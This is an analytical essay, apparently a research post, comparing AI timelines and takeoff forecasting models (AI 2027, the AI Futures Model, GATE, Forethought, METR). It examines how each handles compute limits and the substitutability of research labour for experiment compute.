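The effect on forecast dates depends on how much labour AI adds. Suppose a milestone needs 10 years of work at today's pace. If AI adds no labour, a forecaster who models only labour correctly predicts 10 years, while one who doubles the capability trend predicts 5. With a hundred times the labour, the work actually takes one year, but the labour-only forecaster predicts five weeks and the doubled-trend forecaster predicts six months.

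### How to tell the mistakes apart

One way to tell the two apart is to compare the forecast with the past. If a forecast assumes capability gains twice as fast as the real trend, it will also be wrong about the years before AI did any research, which anyone with old benchmark results can check. A forecast that leaves out compute may pass this check, because the forecaster will have set its starting pace to match what happened.

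Another way to tell the two errors apart is to run the forecast without AI labour. This removes the overestimate of what AI labour can do but does not change the error in the doubled trend.

A forecaster can also cut the supply of chips in the model and see whether the forecast changes. In the last row of the table, halving the chips slows true progress by 29%. The forecast with the doubled trend slows by the same percentage, but the labour-only forecast doesn't change. If the number of chips doubled, the labour-only forecast would be too slow. Leaving out compute therefore makes a forecast too early only when labour grows faster than the supply of chips.

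*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labour rather than compute. In its main model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute raised to a power λ, so halving that compute slows progress by a factor of 2^λ, while adding a thousand AI researchers would not speed it up. The paper defends leaving out labour as plausible and simple, and acknowledges that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. An appendix adds human researchers to the model.

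### When labour gets the credit for compute

The comparison with the past is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who leaves out compute will probably use past data to estimate how much labour matters. By Greenblatt's figures, experiment compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and research labour by only three or four.

Suppose labour grew by four factors of ten and compute by eight. Under the even Cobb–Douglas function, total research input grew by (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 factors of ten. To explain the same growth with labour alone, a forecaster has to give labour an exponent of 6 / 4 = 1.5. This labour-only model fits the past exactly, but it overestimates the effect of adding labour while chips stay fixed. For ten times the labour, it predicts research 10^1.5 ≈ 32 times as fast, while the Cobb–Douglas function gives 3.2 times. For a hundred times the labour, it predicts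 1,000 times instead of 10.

Fitting the model to history therefore increases the error from a factor of 3.2 to 10 in one case and from 10 to 100 in the other. It also introduces an error even when no AI is involved. If the company stopped adding chips but kept hiring people, the fitted model would still predict that progress would accelerate as it always had.

### The two halves of AI 2027's timelines model

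Compute keeps growing in AI 2027's timelines model, unlike in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff model. The timelines model, written mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, measures the distance to the superhuman coder (SC) in months of progress at the 2024 pace, then calculates how fast AI companies would cover it.

The forecast has two versions. The simpler one extends the trend in time horizons until AI can do tasks long enough for it to count as a superhuman coder (SC). The other starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds time for AI to gain the abilities it would still lack, such as working in very large codebases or without automatic feedback.

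Both versions assume that algorithms and compute each supplied half of AI progress in 2024. The pace of progress relative to that year is

(V + K) / 2,

where V is the speed of algorithmic progress and K is the speed at which compute grows. V starts at about 1.1 and rises to the SC's progress multiplier, for which AI 2027 gives medians of 8.5 (Lifland) and 5.5 (Jurkovic). K stays at 1 until 2029 and then drops to 0.5, because the authors doubted that companies could keep increasing their spending so fast. With Lifland's figures, overall progress runs at 1.05 times the 2024 pace at the start and 4.75 times at the end.

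The averaging accounts for one compute limit, which is that AI researchers can't make chips arrive sooner. But chips don't affect V, so the equation can't represent a shortage of experiment compute. If the chip supply stopped growing, K would be zero. The pace would then fall from 1.05 to 0.55 at the start, or by almost half, but from 4.75 to 4.25 just before the SC arrives, or by about a tenth. In this model a chip shortage matters less as AI does more of the research, although that is when experiments are most likely to be the bottleneck.

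Lifland and Jurkovic considered this bottleneck when they chose values for V. In AI 2027 they suggest that AI able to match the best humans on RE-Bench might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that this might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15% after accounting for compute bottlenecks. With a Cobb–Douglas function, these two numbers imply an exponent on labour of ln(1.15) / ln(1.5) ≈ 0.34. That leaves compute with a weight of about two thirds, the same as Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending. The SC's multiplier also drew on the takeoff forecast, whose multipliers allow for scarce chips. The model's parameter values therefore partly account for compute limits, but because its research equation omits compute, those values stay fixed even if the chip supply differs from what was assumed.

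### Time horizons that double faster and faster

The timelines model's clearest assumption of faster gains is that each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, which the authors call superexponential growth. Lifland gave this a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%. Both gave most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

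The starting point is a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and in the superexponential case each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder (SC) is a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. That is 80,000 times the starting horizon of 15 minutes, so reaching it takes 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months, and 37 months in the superexponential case.

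These are months at the 2024 pace, before AI speeds up any research. The assumption is about how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows, whatever causes that growth. Its effect increases as AI improves, as does the effect of leaving out compute. But the assumption's effect would increase even if AI did none of the research, so running the model without AI labour still distinguishes the two.

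Under this formula, the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal points out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the curve could start at a nanosecond and still reach an SC before the end of 2029. Peter Johnson, who had examined the code soon after publication, made the same criticism and added that the extrapolated trends did not account for limits on labour or chips.

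AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the model ties the ease of a doubling to the AI's current ability and not to the date. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the result depend heavily on the first doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

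Their main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If reaching that point takes only a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings have to speed up eventually. They also think going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, since very long tasks reuse the same planning and error correction. titotal doubts this holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

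The argument from infinite horizons is fairly convincing about the long run, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins. To test his intuition, Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be before working out what the estimates implied. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between tasks of a few hours and tasks of a few weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. By his estimates, the curve speeds up too early and not enough later. He kept the same kind of curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

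Past data are less useful for detecting a missing compute constraint than for detecting a trend that is simply twice too fast. titotal found two accelerating curves that fit METR's eleven time horizon measurements about equally well. By 2030, one curve predicts an infinite time horizon, while the other predicts a horizon of tasks that take a few months.

### Taking out the AI speed-ups

In the timelines model, the time until an SC arrives is roughly the distance in 2024-months multiplied by the fraction of that time the companies need. The distance depends on the assumed trend, and the fraction depends on how much AI speeds up research.

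It is possible to reconstruct the fraction from the published method. V rises exponentially from V₀ to V₁ as the work proceeds, and as long as compute keeps its 2024 growth rate, adding up the small steps gives

2 × ln[V₁(1 + V₀) / (V₀(1 + V₁))] / ln(V₁/V₀).

With 1.1 and 8.5 this is 0.52, so AI help roughly halves the time. The distance is 77 months with exponential horizons and 41 with superexponential ones, including the model's 4 months for making the SC fast and cheap. Multiplying these by 0.52 and counting from April 2025 gives July 2028 and December 2026, after subtracting about a month because companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. These dates are close to the September 2028 and January 2027 that AI Futures Project reports for the original model.

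Johnson argued that the AI speed-ups dominated the result and that ordinary readers wouldn't realise this. Another commenter doubted that they made a huge difference. Before seeing a run of the model without the speed-ups, this commenter guessed that they bring the SC about 1.5 times sooner, so removing them would move Lifland's median in the more detailed version from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. The run gave a median of March 2031.

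Johnson wasn't satisfied, because he thought other parameters contained further speed-ups. For example, the detailed version assumes a faster doubling time once AI has mastered RE-Bench. Lifland replied that this wouldn't change much, because most of the forecast time in that version comes from things other than extending the horizon trend.

The experiment also puts a limit on how much the missing compute term could matter. Even if chips were so scarce that AI labour achieved nothing before the SC, the median would move by only a little over two years. This limit doesn't cover slower growth in compute, which would also slow research done without AI, or the period after the SC, when the takeoff model uses much larger multipliers.

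### An error that the past exposed

Some of those two years came from a programming mistake. titotal ran the speed-up formula back to 2022 and got a research speed of about 0.6 times the speed without AI. That would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down, whereas Jurkovic guessed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

Lifland had meant the model to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, so that going from a 10% to a 20% speed-up would be about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The code interpolated the whole multiplier instead. If *x* is the share of the distance covered, the two formulas are

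published: V = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

intended: V = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x.

The published and intended formulas agree at the start and the end, but halfway through, the published one gives 3.06 and the intended one gives 1.87. Using the intended formula in the reconstruction raises the fraction from 0.52 to 0.65, which adds about 10 months to the exponential case. AI Futures Project found that the correction delays the median in the simpler version by 9 months.

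The corrected formula never gives a multiplier below 1 for any past date. The forecasters also collected six people's estimates of past multipliers before checking the formula's values, and the two matched reasonably well. After the correction, the superexponential horizon curve fitted the old data better and the exponential curve fitted it worse, which the forecasters attributed largely to luck.

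This mistake resembles leaving out compute, since neither has any effect when AI adds nothing to research. titotal could find it by looking at the past only because it implied something absurd there. Leaving out experiment compute implies nothing absurd about 2022, when AI added little labour and companies were buying more chips every year.

The correction also weakens one of Johnson's objections. AI 2027 cites METR's finding that horizons doubled every 3.5 months in 2024–2025, compared with every 7 months over 2019–2025, as evidence for superexponential growth. Johnson objected that this counted the evidence twice, because the model already had AI speeding up research, which could explain the same data. The objection was fair for the published code, in which progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. After the correction, AI help makes progress only about 5% faster in 2025, which would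 shorten a 7-month doubling time to 6.7 months.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought it likely that horizons had lengthened faster because companies had begun in 2024 to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He expected growth to slow again once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute and companies could no longer increase its share so quickly. If he is right, a forecaster who extends the faster trend leaves out a limit on compute and, as a result, assumes capability gains that are too fast.

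### Where five extra years came from

When AI Futures Project replaced its old model in December 2025, it compared the two models using Lifland's median parameters and superexponential time horizon growth in both. The forecast for the superhuman coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the delay of nearly five years to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of correction |
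|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year | Trend assumption |
| Weaker effects of AI before the SC | 2 years | Omission of diminishing returns, and speed-ups set too high |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Trend assumption about inputs |
| Experiment compute added to research | 1 year | Omission of compute |

About 0.6 years of that delay came from updating the parameter estimates with measured horizons at 80% success. These horizons had grown more slowly than the old median predicted, so the earlier trend was too fast.

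The two years for weaker AI effects have several causes. The old model didn't properly account for diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. If instead every doubling of cumulative effort brings the same gain, and human effort already grows at a steady rate, then doubling all future effort eventually adds just one extra doubling to the total, which puts software ahead by a fixed amount. The forecasters had also set AI's speed-ups before the SC too high, half because of the programming mistake and half because they had interpolated more optimistically. All of these causes concern how research responds to extra labour, and none involves chips.

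Slower growth in compute and staff would delay the SC even if AI did no research, so this slowdown belongs with the trend assumptions. The old model already included a later slowdown, and the new one projects slower growth for the leading company. Past data can't show whether that projection is right.

Of the four delays in the table, only the last, of one year, comes from correcting an omission of compute. The forecasters' description of the old model as labour-only fits the April 2025 version, but Lifland's update that May had already begun to combine labour with compute. In the simpler version, that change, which also introduced diminishing returns, delayed the median by 13 months. The size of each delay depends on the order of the changes. Adding experiment compute matters less once AI contributes less labour, so it would probably have caused a delay of more than a year if the forecasters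 had added it before weakening the AI speed-ups.

Even so, the assumed trend in horizons seems to matter more than experiment compute before coding is fully automated. The new model calls this milestone the automated coder (AC). When Kokotajlo switched the model from superexponential to exponential horizon growth and kept his other parameters, AC arrived in 2034, five years later than with superexponential growth. If horizons also kept doubling about every four months, as they had recently, AC arrived in 2030.

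## What do the data say about whether labour can replace compute?

Erdil and Barnett had no estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, so they used one from American manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu then made the first attempt to measure it, and got two estimates, 2.58 and −0.10. With equal weights on labour and compute, an elasticity of 2.58 means that a thousand times the labour on the same chips makes research about 330 times as fast. The other estimate is slightly below zero, the lowest value possible in theory, at which the extra labour would not speed up research at all.

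### How prices reveal the elasticity

The method assumes that companies buy their inputs as cheaply as they can. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, it will barely change the mix. For a CES function the relationship is

ln(C / L) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant,

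where C is research compute, L is the number of employees, w is the wage, p is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

The data have one observation per company per year, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

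Many of Whitfill and Wu's inputs are guesses. Financial statements give staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI up to 2018, but the other wages come from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Headcounts include people who do no research. They price compute at what cloud providers charged for the chips each company was probably using. Research compute is the crudest figure. They divide Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three, because a news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training.

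The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This adds the term (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) to the equation. The table gives both estimates and, in brackets, standard errors that allow for the guesswork in the data.

| Sample or method | σ if the input is compute | σ if the input is frontier-size experiments |
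|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute price | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Without that allowance, the standard errors of the main estimates are 0.34 and 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the second estimate, −0.10, is well within the margin of error of zero. The value two standard errors above that estimate is 0.74, so it doesn't rule out the 0.7 from manufacturing.

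Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but the last row is an exception. Its estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which makes labour and compute weak complements. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside the range Davidson prefers and, with equal weights, puts the ceiling at about 325 times today's pace. The first estimate implied no ceiling, and calculating the price of compute differently was enough to produce a distant one, though the margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

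### The same purchases, counted in two ways

If the price of compute fell tenfold relative to wages, a company with a constant staff would use 300 times as much compute, both for research and for its largest training run.

The implied elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on the unit in which compute is measured. If it is measured in operations, the price relative to wages fell by a factor of ten and the company bought 300 times as much per employee, which implies an elasticity of ln(300) / ln(10) ≈ 2.5. If it is measured in experiments as large as the largest run, the price rose, because each experiment now takes 300 times as many operations at a tenth of the price per operation. An experiment therefore costs 30 times as much relative to wages, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. This implies an elasticity of zero, meaning that the company apparently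 can't replace these experiments with labour.

This is roughly what happened between 2014 and 2024, which is why the two estimates point in opposite directions. To choose between them, we need to know whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. If experiments stay at a thousandth of the frontier size, their small size doesn't affect the estimate, because they still grow as fast as frontier models do.

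Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The first uses better data. In favour of the second, they argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate changed completely.

This test is weaker than it seems because the paper assumes that research compute is a third of training compute in every year. The number of frontier-size experiments in the data is therefore constant, and the paper warns that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over time. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so any error in training compute appears on both sides. This tends to push the second estimate down even if labour can replace compute quite well.

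The level of the ratio matters less, even though Epoch AI's figures suggest that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute outside final training runs as in them, not a third as much. An error that is the same every year only shifts the constant.

### What the prices can't show

Companies would have bought more compute per employee over this decade even at constant prices, because they learned that larger models worked better and investors gave them the money to build them. With data on four companies over eleven years, it is hard to separate these causes from the effect of prices. Whitfill and Wu used local wages to try to isolate changes in pay that the companies hadn't caused. This gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13, similar to their earlier ones.

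Readers of an early version questioned whether companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by half, while doubling its chips would raise it by less than a fifth. If that is right, extra researchers would contribute about 2.5 times as much as extra chips, and a company that minimised its costs would spend about 2.5 times as much on them. OpenAI spent about 0.7 times as much on salaries as on research compute in 2024. Companies may well hire fewer people than the model implies, because good researchers are scarce and a fast-growing company can absorb only a limited number at a time.

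The most serious objection for forecasting is that hiring more people differs from having faster or smarter ones. Davidson had already raised this objection about the manufacturing data. Whitfill and Wu list the assumption that all labour is alike among their limitations, along with the small sample, the unreliable data and the CES formula itself.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

The case for frontier-size experiments would be stronger if new algorithms worked much better in large models than in small ones, since researchers could then easily miss a good idea in a small trial. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with and without the innovations of the past decade.

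One study examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the main design for language models before the transformer. Including published estimates for innovations the study hadn't tested still left the total gain below a factor of 100.

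Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer was worth a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data was worth another 3.7. They put the total gain at 3,360, so these two changes account for

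ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 88%

of the progress on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run, the total gain might be only about 20.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to modern scale is very long, and nobody knows how well a carefully tuned LSTM would do at that scale. The two innovations still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is 25% larger or smaller. The study covers only the period up to 2023, before companies put much compute into reinforcement learning.

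*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, contains nearly the opposite result. In its statistical fits to historical models, almost none of the progress came from changes in how performance improves with scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they trained the designs under matched conditions, whereas newer algorithms and larger budgets came together in the historical record. But they found strong scale dependence in only two changes, one in architecture and one in how companies size their models.

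These results concern the compute that trains the final model, so they matter to forecasts that hold the number of chips fixed, both directly and through experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until the company gets more chips.

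They also suggest an innocent explanation, that companies looked for algorithms that suited large runs because they were scaling up. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Scale dependence could even help a company whose budget is frozen at a high level, because the capability gained while a budget stays fixed can be substantially greater when that budget is larger (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025).

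### How much compute did past discoveries take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that the developers of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He estimated the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations, but some of these still needed many chips to test.

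About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations could have been developed with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic never published. The count also treats all innovations as equally valuable. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. Losing half the innovations could therefore reduce progress by much more than half.

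Both sides can cite the transformer as evidence. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, which is a trivial amount of compute today. But Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year to reach 1.3 × 10²² operations in 2023. Extending that trend back to 2017 gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, so those experiments used about 15 times the training compute of a typical notable model at the time.

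Barnett also found that the compute behind an innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.86 to 3.38, if one ignores those that needed almost none. Comparing this with the 4.1-fold growth of training budgets gives

ln(2.53) / ln(4.1) ≈ 0.66.

When training runs grew 100-fold, the experiments behind a typical innovation grew about 100^0.66 ≈ 21-fold. This exponent is 0 in Whitfill and Wu's first version, where experiments needn't grow at all, and 1 in their second, where experiments grow in proportion to training runs. The published record falls between the two. But it shows only how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to find the minimum.

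### A calculation from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates of the elasticity inconclusive. Their own model follows a loop in which better AI increases research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips if

return to research × response of effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

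They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both grew about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor then has to exceed 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher must make research more than about 15% more productive.

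The real figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI lets them produce about four times as much. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, although the gain per point has probably been rising.

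Scarce experiment compute would lower this figure further, because the fourfold gain applies to people's work, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of a third in a Cobb–Douglas function, research becomes 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as productive, a gain of 3% per point. If labour and experiments are strong complements, each further point also adds less research effort than the last while experiment compute stays fixed.

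The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency but also list a recent estimate of tenfold. The higher figure would more than double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Labour and experiment compute both grew about threefold a year, so their estimate of the return is 1 whatever weight each input gets. The calculation therefore can't show how much compute mattered.

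### Eight times the code

Anthropic's code output has grown far more than anyone claims research has. The company reports that AI writes over 80% of its code and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the real gain.

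A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, because much of the extra code would only add to the experiments waiting to run. Anthropic notes that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute.

Other explanations fit equally well. People have to review the code, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck if reviewers can't keep up. People also still choose most of the research directions, so a shortage of good ideas would have the same effect. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, such as 800 fixes for a class of minor errors that would have taken a person an estimated four years. Lines of code measure quantity, so part of the gap may not be real.

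Data on queues would help distinguish these explanations. If chips were the limit, experiments that were ready to run would wait longer for a place on the cluster, whereas slow review would leave finished code waiting for approval. Anthropic has not published either waiting time. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started so low that it is still small. If it is now large, that would suggest OpenAI is not very short of compute for experiments, since a company that was would be reluctant to divert much of it to writing code.

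Tests of AI systems as researchers give mixed results. In one of Anthropic's projects, AI agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. The abundant labour helped a great deal in these small experiments, but the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

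METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, then mostly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run, well before human researchers did. *TasteVal* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. It tested Claude Opus 5 on research tasks at four levels of effort, including one that forced the model to keep thinking while an experiment ran. The model's score, a multiplier on compute, rose with the amount of thinking. More thinking apparently let the model get more out of its experiments, but four settings of a single model can't show where the gains end.

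### Changing one input at a time

All the historical estimates share a weakness, which is that labour and compute grew together. Identifying the elasticity requires changing research compute while holding labour fixed, or the reverse. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would vary both inputs across teams at an AI company. They admit this is expensive, and propose a cheap substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

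The managers' answers would help estimate the weights on labour and compute, but would provide almost no information about the elasticity. With equal weights and fixed chips, doubling the labour makes research 1.41 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas and 1.38 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, a difference too small for any manager to judge. With a hundred times the labour, research is 10 times as fast under Cobb–Douglas and 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4, which a company could tell apart even with rough measurements.

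A company could test whether labour can replace compute by giving several teams the same amount of compute for experiments and very different amounts of AI labour. It can increase AI labour a hundredfold, which it couldn't do by hiring people. Cunningham and colleagues mention AI labour as a cheaper replacement for human labour in such a trial, and the forecasts are also about AI labour. The AI researchers would run on separate chips so that they don't use up the compute meant for experiments, and the teams would need enough time to adapt their methods to the new mix of labour and compute. The company would then have to test the teams' best ideas in a much larger training run, because an improvement that works only in small models would make labour look like a better replacement for compute than it is.

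## How do other forecasting models build compute limits in?

Most other forecasting models include compute in their equations, so a user can change the supply of chips and see how the forecast dates change. The models differ in what determines the chip supply and in how much more progress extra labour can get from the same chips.

Tom Davidson published a compute-centred model of AI takeoff in 2023. Epoch AI described its model in *GATE* (2025), and Forethought simulated a software intelligence explosion in the same year. AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Two months later, Thomas Kwa presented a much smaller related model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

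| Model | Supply of chips | How compute limits research | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Grows with spending and better chips | Experiments are an input to research | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE | Grows with investment, but fast growth costs extra | Experiments are an input to research | AGI in 2034 |
| Forethought | Fixed once AI does the research | Smaller speed-up at the start | Median r of 1.2, so progress accelerates |
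| AI Futures Model | Projected separately | Ceiling on the gains from coding, but not on those from research taste | Superhuman coder in December 2031 |
| METR | Projected separately | Cobb–Douglas, with no ceiling | AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032 |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost everything people can. The dates in the last column refer to different milestones, so the models agree less closely than they appear to.

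### Models in which investment buys the chips

Davidson started with an estimate of how much training compute AGI would need, based on comparisons with the human brain. He divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute an AI needs to do all of them than to do 20% of them. His central estimate was about 3.5 factors of ten. He expected effective compute to grow by about 1.3 factors of ten a year while AI crossed this gap, which would take

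3.5 / 1.3 ≈ 2.7 years.

In the decade before, effective compute had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed about 0.5 orders of magnitude, better algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1. Davidson expected AI to double the pace of research on algorithms and chips during takeoff, raising their contributions to 0.8 and 0.2, while spending's contribution fell to 0.3. His estimates of takeoff length ranged from six months if the gap is one order of magnitude to 16 years if it is eight.

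According to the AI Futures Project, research in Davidson's model depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers. A Jones-type equation converts that research into software efficiency. The 2040 date in the table is outdated because compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same equations give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

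GATE uses a similar estimate of the compute needed for AGI and adds a model of the whole economy. In this model, investors pay for chips, which train and run more capable AI. The AI takes over more of the economy's tasks, which raises output. GATE includes an adjustment cost for expanding chip production quickly, so the chips can't all arrive at once. It also divides the available compute between training AI and running it.

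Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when the model came out (which implies a level of about 0.2% then). Epoch AI called this an early result and was still studying how robust it was.

Both models are more useful for the years before full automation than after it. AI Futures Project notes that neither Davidson nor GATE claims to model the later period well. The main question for that period is how much automated researchers can achieve before new chips arrive, which Forethought built its simulation to answer.

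### Fixed chips and three unknowns

Forethought's simulation starts when AI can do all AI research, and it adds no chips after that. The result depends on the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort (r), and the distance to the limits of what software can achieve on given hardware.

The initial speed-up is where scarce experiment compute matters most. Forethought's median of 8, for 900 times the labour, already allows for it. The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, at which each doubling of research speed takes

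2^(1/1.2) / 2 ≈ 0.89

times as long as the one before. If r is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as the median suggests, it is above 1 in about 58% of cases.

The limits on software are between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away. Forethought estimates that software has recently improved by about half an order of magnitude a year, so reaching them would take 12 to 32 years at that pace. Returns get worse as software approaches the limits, and every simulated explosion eventually slows down.

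Using one number, r, to represent the research process makes the simulation easy to understand, but it doesn't show the role of experiments separately. A forecaster who thinks chips will become a tighter bottleneck during the explosion has to lower r by hand, and the model provides no way to work out by how much. AI Futures Project says its own model builds in most of the adjustments that Forethought made to r separately.

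### From coders to experiments

The AI Futures Model divides research into coding, which includes everything needed to run an experiment, and research taste. A shortage of chips affects the two very differently.

The model first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs, mainly by extending the trend in time horizons. As AI approaches that level, the share of coding tasks it can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve would level off at 105%, so the share reaches 100% and AI eventually does all the coding. Until then, human and AI coders divide the tasks between them, and a CES function with ρ = −2 combines their output. This gives an elasticity of substitution of only a third, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit total coding output.

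Next, the model allows for the difficulty of working in parallel. It raises coding labour to the power 0.5, so a hundred times as many coders achieve as much as the original staff working ten times as fast. It also raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times as much. A second CES function combines the two into experiment throughput, X:

X = (a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

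C is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and both equal 1 today. The default ρ is about −0.155, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.87 and makes coding and compute slight complements. According to METR, the plausible range for ρ includes zero, where the function becomes Cobb–Douglas.

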